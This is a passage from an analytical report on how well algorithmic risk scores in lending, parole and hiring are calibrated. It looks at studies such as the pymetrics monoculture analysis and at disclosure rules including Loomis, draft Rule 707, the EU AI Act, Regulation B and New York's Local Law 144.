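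Like many other models that ignore sex, this one overstated women's risk. Women on the platform therefore paid more than their risk justified.

The error favored Black borrowers, who got lower interest rates than other borrowers at the same true risk. Coots and colleagues calculate that adding race and sex to the model would correct the calibration for every group. This would help women, whose approval rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points, but hurt Black borrowers, whose approval rate would fall by 3 points and whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

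This doesn't show that lending as a whole favours Black borrowers, because the audit covers only the prices paid by people who got loans. If a lender turned away creditworthy Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly, a comparison of profits wouldn't detect the refusals. A cheap loan can also harm a borrower who later defaults.

Accurate prices might not be fair, either. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in whether relatives can help them when money is short. If so, a lender using a calibrated model would charge some borrowers more because their families are poorer.

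American credit law would forbid the correction, and a lender might not notice that it needed one. The reconstruction had an AUC of 0.665 without race and sex and 0.667 with them, so a check of ranking ability would have shown almost no difference.

#### Noise in the credit file

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that American credit scores were noisier predictors of default for historically under-served groups. The main cause was that these groups' credit files often contain little information, not that the formula omits race.

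Adding race would therefore correct the errors on the lending platform but do little about this noise, since no adjustment can recover payments that nobody recorded. Using an economic model of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the gap in approval rates would shrink by about half if the scores were equally precise for everyone. The scores they studied are also statistical. A language model could reduce the noise if it read documents that a credit score ignores, such as bank statements, but not if it read only the same thin credit file.

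### A "moderate" rating that bars parole

Since August 2024, Louisiana has let most people already in its prisons seek parole only if TIGER, the state's risk score, rates them low risk. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* describes Calvin Alexander, who uses a wheelchair and had a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials told him that his "moderate" rating had made him ineligible.

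The state developed TIGER, a statistical score, with university researchers about a decade ago to decide which prisoners needed counselling or training. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some would be ineligible for parole anyway. Parole releases fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The score can't account for the whole fall, because the law also required the parole board to be unanimous and prisoners to keep a clean record for longer.

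Even if the score were perfectly calibrated, the rule would exclude many people who won't reoffend. Suppose "moderate" means a 40% chance of reoffending. Of every 100 people with that rating, 60 won't reoffend, but the rule denies all 100 a hearing. Stating the uncertainty in their files wouldn't help them, because the law doesn't let any official act on it.

A hearing can also bring out facts that the score doesn't use. Most of TIGER's factors, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, concern the past, and none covers what a person has done in prison to change. In 2021, the board released Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history, after a prison warden described his progress. Under the new law, the board could not have heard the warden. Nearly four years after his release, Allen had not violated his parole. His success doesn't prove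 the rating wrong, since most people with a 40% risk succeed.

The bill's author argued that the rule would make room for deserving applications by removing unrealistic ones. That argument is weakened by the board's own figures, which show that the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Consistency might be a better argument for the law. Before it passed, some board members refused to release anyone with a moderate or high rating, while others looked mainly at progress in prison, so the result could depend on who sat on the board. The law removes that arbitrariness by refusing release to everyone with a moderate or high rating.

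The rule also makes the score harder to check, because people rated moderate will now mostly leave prison at the end of their sentences, when they are older.

### One hiring tool, many employers

If enough employers rely on the same hiring tool, it can shut people out of jobs even when no rule excludes them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, which Stanford HAI summarises in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. The researchers obtained 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022.

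Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A statistical model for each job, rather than a language model, turns the results into a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends anyone who scores above 0.5.

The vendor trains each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The score therefore reflects how closely an applicant plays like current staff, and a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of doing well in the job. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the score predicts performance.

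#### Averages that hide the gap

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, is above the regulators' threshold of 0.8. But people apply for particular jobs, and the results looked worse when each job was considered separately. About 11% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% and 15%.

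If Black and Asian applicants for these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. The true number may be higher, because only 40% of applicants stated their race.

#### The same person rejected everywhere

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from pymetrics, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Pymetrics rejected an average of 41.8% of applicants for a position. If its decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of people would have been rejected for all four positions and 0.02% for all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but a more careful calculation by Bommasani and colleagues also found significantly more repeated rejection than expected by chance.

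A likely reason is that applicants can take the games only once every 330 days, so the models for different employers judge them on the same results. The researchers found no such pattern in the experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to American companies, where a rejection by one employer did little to predict the next employer's decision.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether shared tools increase exclusion. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether or not the employers use the same tool. But if a shared tool underrates someone, she can be among the ten every time she looks for work.

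Some people may be rejected repeatedly because they are poor candidates for every job they try, not because the models are wrong. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so no one was rejected by all of them. An applicant would still need to try about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

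The same could happen with language models if many hiring products rely on one of them.

#### The case against Workday

A California lawsuit tests whether a software company can be liable for this kind of screening. Derek Mobley sued the hiring-software company Workday in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claimed that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined.

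A judge has since let claims under California law go ahead in the case, as Law360 reports in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs are also seeking to sue on behalf of a wider class, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse that class and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

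- Employers made the decisions, and each one chose whether to switch on the three disputed features.
- Most of the 15,000 have no evidence that any of these features scored, ranked or screened them.
- The plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Most job applications fail, so a biased tool could cause many extra rejections without making one employer's replies look different from another's. The court has not ruled on any of these points. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

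Two of the features compare an application with a job posting, and the third helps recruiters find past applicants. Bot Mutiny doesn't say whether any of the three uses a language model. A court could find that the features discriminate without learning whether their scores predict job performance.

The dispute over who was scored shows why disclosure matters before anyone discusses error rates. An applicant who doesn't know a score exists can't challenge it. The laws below differ in what must be disclosed, who receives it (a judge, a buyer, the public or the person scored), and whether they receive it before the decision.

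### Written cautions for Wisconsin judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided what judges must know about COMPAS scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score whose formula was a trade secret, that it described groups rather than him, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

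The court upheld the sentence. It accepted the use of sex because it made the score more accurate, the same reason that favours separate tools for men and women. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that the report they receive before sentencing must contain written cautions:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the score.
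- The score is based on group data, so it can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS gives minority offenders high ratings disproportionately often.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

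The fourth caution comes closest to addressing calibration. It warns the judge that nobody has checked the score on local defendants, but it doesn't require anyone to do so. If someone later found that 35% of Wisconsin defendants with a given score were rearrested, but only 20% of women with that score were, the cautions wouldn't require the state to add those figures.

The cautions are also the same for every defendant, so they don't show whether a score is based on thousands of similar people or a few. Experiments give little reason to expect readers to work this out unaided. The ruling concerns COMPAS, and a court that received a language model's estimate would need different cautions, such as a warning that the number may change when someone rewords the prompt.

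### Machine output at trial

Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would go further than a caution and require proof of reliability. American courts already test the methods of expert witnesses, but a party might avoid the test by presenting a machine's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the rule in May. The new draft would require the party to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and to warn the other side in advance. An expert would normally have to explain the system, although other proof would be enough in exceptional cases.

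In its explanatory note, the committee tells courts to consider questions that matter for calibration, such as whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. A language model tested only on exam questions would have trouble meeting these standards if it were used to predict rearrest.

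The note also gives weight to "a low rate of error", a measure that suits face-recognition matches better than forecasts. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 defendants a 30% risk of rearrest, predicting "no rearrest" for all of them will be wrong about 30% of the time. A court that asked only for the error rate could reject a calibrated forecast, or accept an uncalibrated forecast of an event so rare that predicting "no" is nearly always right.

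The rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). In May the committee decided not to seek new public comments yet, and it planned to consult technology experts in the fall. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from the advocacy group LCJ, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

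Even if it passed, the rule would cover only evidence presented at trial. Courts use risk scores most in bail, sentencing and probation hearings, where the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply. Those rules also don't bind state courts, which handle most criminal cases.

### What the EU will require from December 2027

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including choosing job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness, and some uses by police and courts, such as assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. The duties depend on how a system is used, so they cover both language models and statistical scores. A bank that adapts a general-purpose language model to score borrowers can become subject to the duties of the system's provider.

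Three articles bear directly on uncertainty:

- **Accuracy information (Articles 13 and 15).** The provider must state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions it gives to the organisation that will use the system. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people who supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it.
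- **Automation bias (also Article 14).** The system must come with what supervisors need to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

The Act doesn't specify which metric a provider must use, so a provider could report an AUC of 0.85 and nothing about calibration. The reference to specific groups is more promising, but providers could dispute when "where appropriate" applies, and they could again report only the AUC for each group.

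The oversight duty has a similar gap. Warning a loan officer that people over-rely on machines is easier than helping her spot a bad estimate. The Act doesn't require her to record her own estimate before seeing the system's.

The person being judged gets less information than the organisation using the system. The organisation must tell her that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about her, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets her ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither rule requires the organisation to tell her how often the system is wrong about people like her.

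None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III uses on August 2, 2026, but an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) and moved the date to December 2, 2027 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which contain the duties on accuracy and oversight. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it depends on the delayed definition of a high-risk system, so it may have little effect before December 2027.

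### Reasons for a refused loan

American lenders must already explain why they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and failing to reach the required score doesn't count as one. If the lender used a credit score from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it.

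Neither law requires disclosure of an error rate. If the bank refused the applicant with 14 months of credit history, it could give "limited credit history" as the reason. It would not have to reveal that it had put her risk of default at 18%, or that 22% of similar borrowers had defaulted.

Reasons are probably more useful to the applicant than an error rate would be, because she can respond to them by waiting or by sending bank statements. But the reasons can be true even when the risk estimate is wrong. For example, a short credit history might justify raising her estimated risk from 12% to 18%, but a badly calibrated model might raise it to 35%, and she would receive the same notice either way.

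Language models make the duty harder to meet. Phi-2's explanation listed facts that had lowered the risk as reasons against the applicant. A lender that copied an explanation like that into a notice would give a false reason, and the applicant could not tell that it was false.

### Selection rates in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially help to decide whom to hire or promote, which can include a language model that scores CVs. Employers that use such a tool must obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

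The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Each group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to check whether people with high scores do better at work.

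A miscalibrated tool can therefore get better results than a calibrated one. Suppose two tools each recommend anyone they give at least a 60% chance of doing well in a job, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 500 people have an 80% chance and 500 have a 40% chance. In group B, 800 have an 80% chance and 200 have a 40% chance. One tool scores everyone correctly. The other wrongly gives 300 of the strong applicants in group B a score of 40%.

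| | Calibrated model | Miscalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A recommended | 50% | 50% |
| Group B recommended | 80% | 50% |
| Lowest impact ratio | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Share of group B who would do well, among those scored 40% | 40% | 64% |

The second model looks perfectly fair in the audit, although it rejects 300 strong applicants from group B. An employer that corrected the error would have to publish a worse ratio.

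Selection rates still have the advantage that an auditor can calculate them for every applicant without waiting for job outcomes. They are also harder to distort through supervisors' biased ratings. If such ratings produced group B's higher success rate, the gap in the first column would be suspect.

The audits also have practical weaknesses. Employers have discretion over whether the law covers their tool, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that this discretion has limited the law's effect. They also point out that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled figures and figures for each position. That difference matters because pooled figures would have shown no problem with pymetrics.

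### Which duties would reveal a miscalibrated language model

Suppose a language model overstates risk by ten percentage points for one group and estimates it correctly for everyone else. In court, the error could keep a defendant in jail. In lending, it could raise an applicant's estimated risk of default from 15% to 25% and lead to a refusal. In hiring, the equivalent error would understate an applicant's chance of success by ten points. The table shows whether each disclosure duty would reveal the error if it applied to this model.

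| Duty | Who gets the information, and when | Would it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's cautions, if a court extended them beyond COMPAS | The judge, before sentencing | No. They raise general doubts but contain no measured error. |
| Draft Rule 707 (not in force) | The judge and the other side, before the evidence is used at trial | Possibly, if the validation tests compare probabilities with outcomes for that group. |
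| EU accuracy information (from December 2027) | The organisation using the system, with its instructions | Only if the provider reports calibration for that group. |
| EU explanation of a decision | The affected person, on request afterwards | No. It covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. |
| US notice of a refused loan | The applicant, after the decision | No. The reasons can be correct when the probability isn't. |
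| New York's bias audit | The public, once a year | No. It may show a gap in selection rates, but not whether the scores are wrong. |

None of the duties in force in December 2026 would reliably reveal the error. Two might reveal it, depending on what the provider or the court chooses to measure.

The comparison that Coots and colleagues made would be more likely to find the error. If the lender priced its loans with the model, the overcharged group would default less often than other borrowers at the same interest rate. The method needs no access to the model and works equally well for a language model and a statistical score. But it finds the error only after enough loans have been repaid or have defaulted, and only among people who got loans. If the lender has changed the model or the prompt by then, somebody would have to repeat the check on the new estimates.
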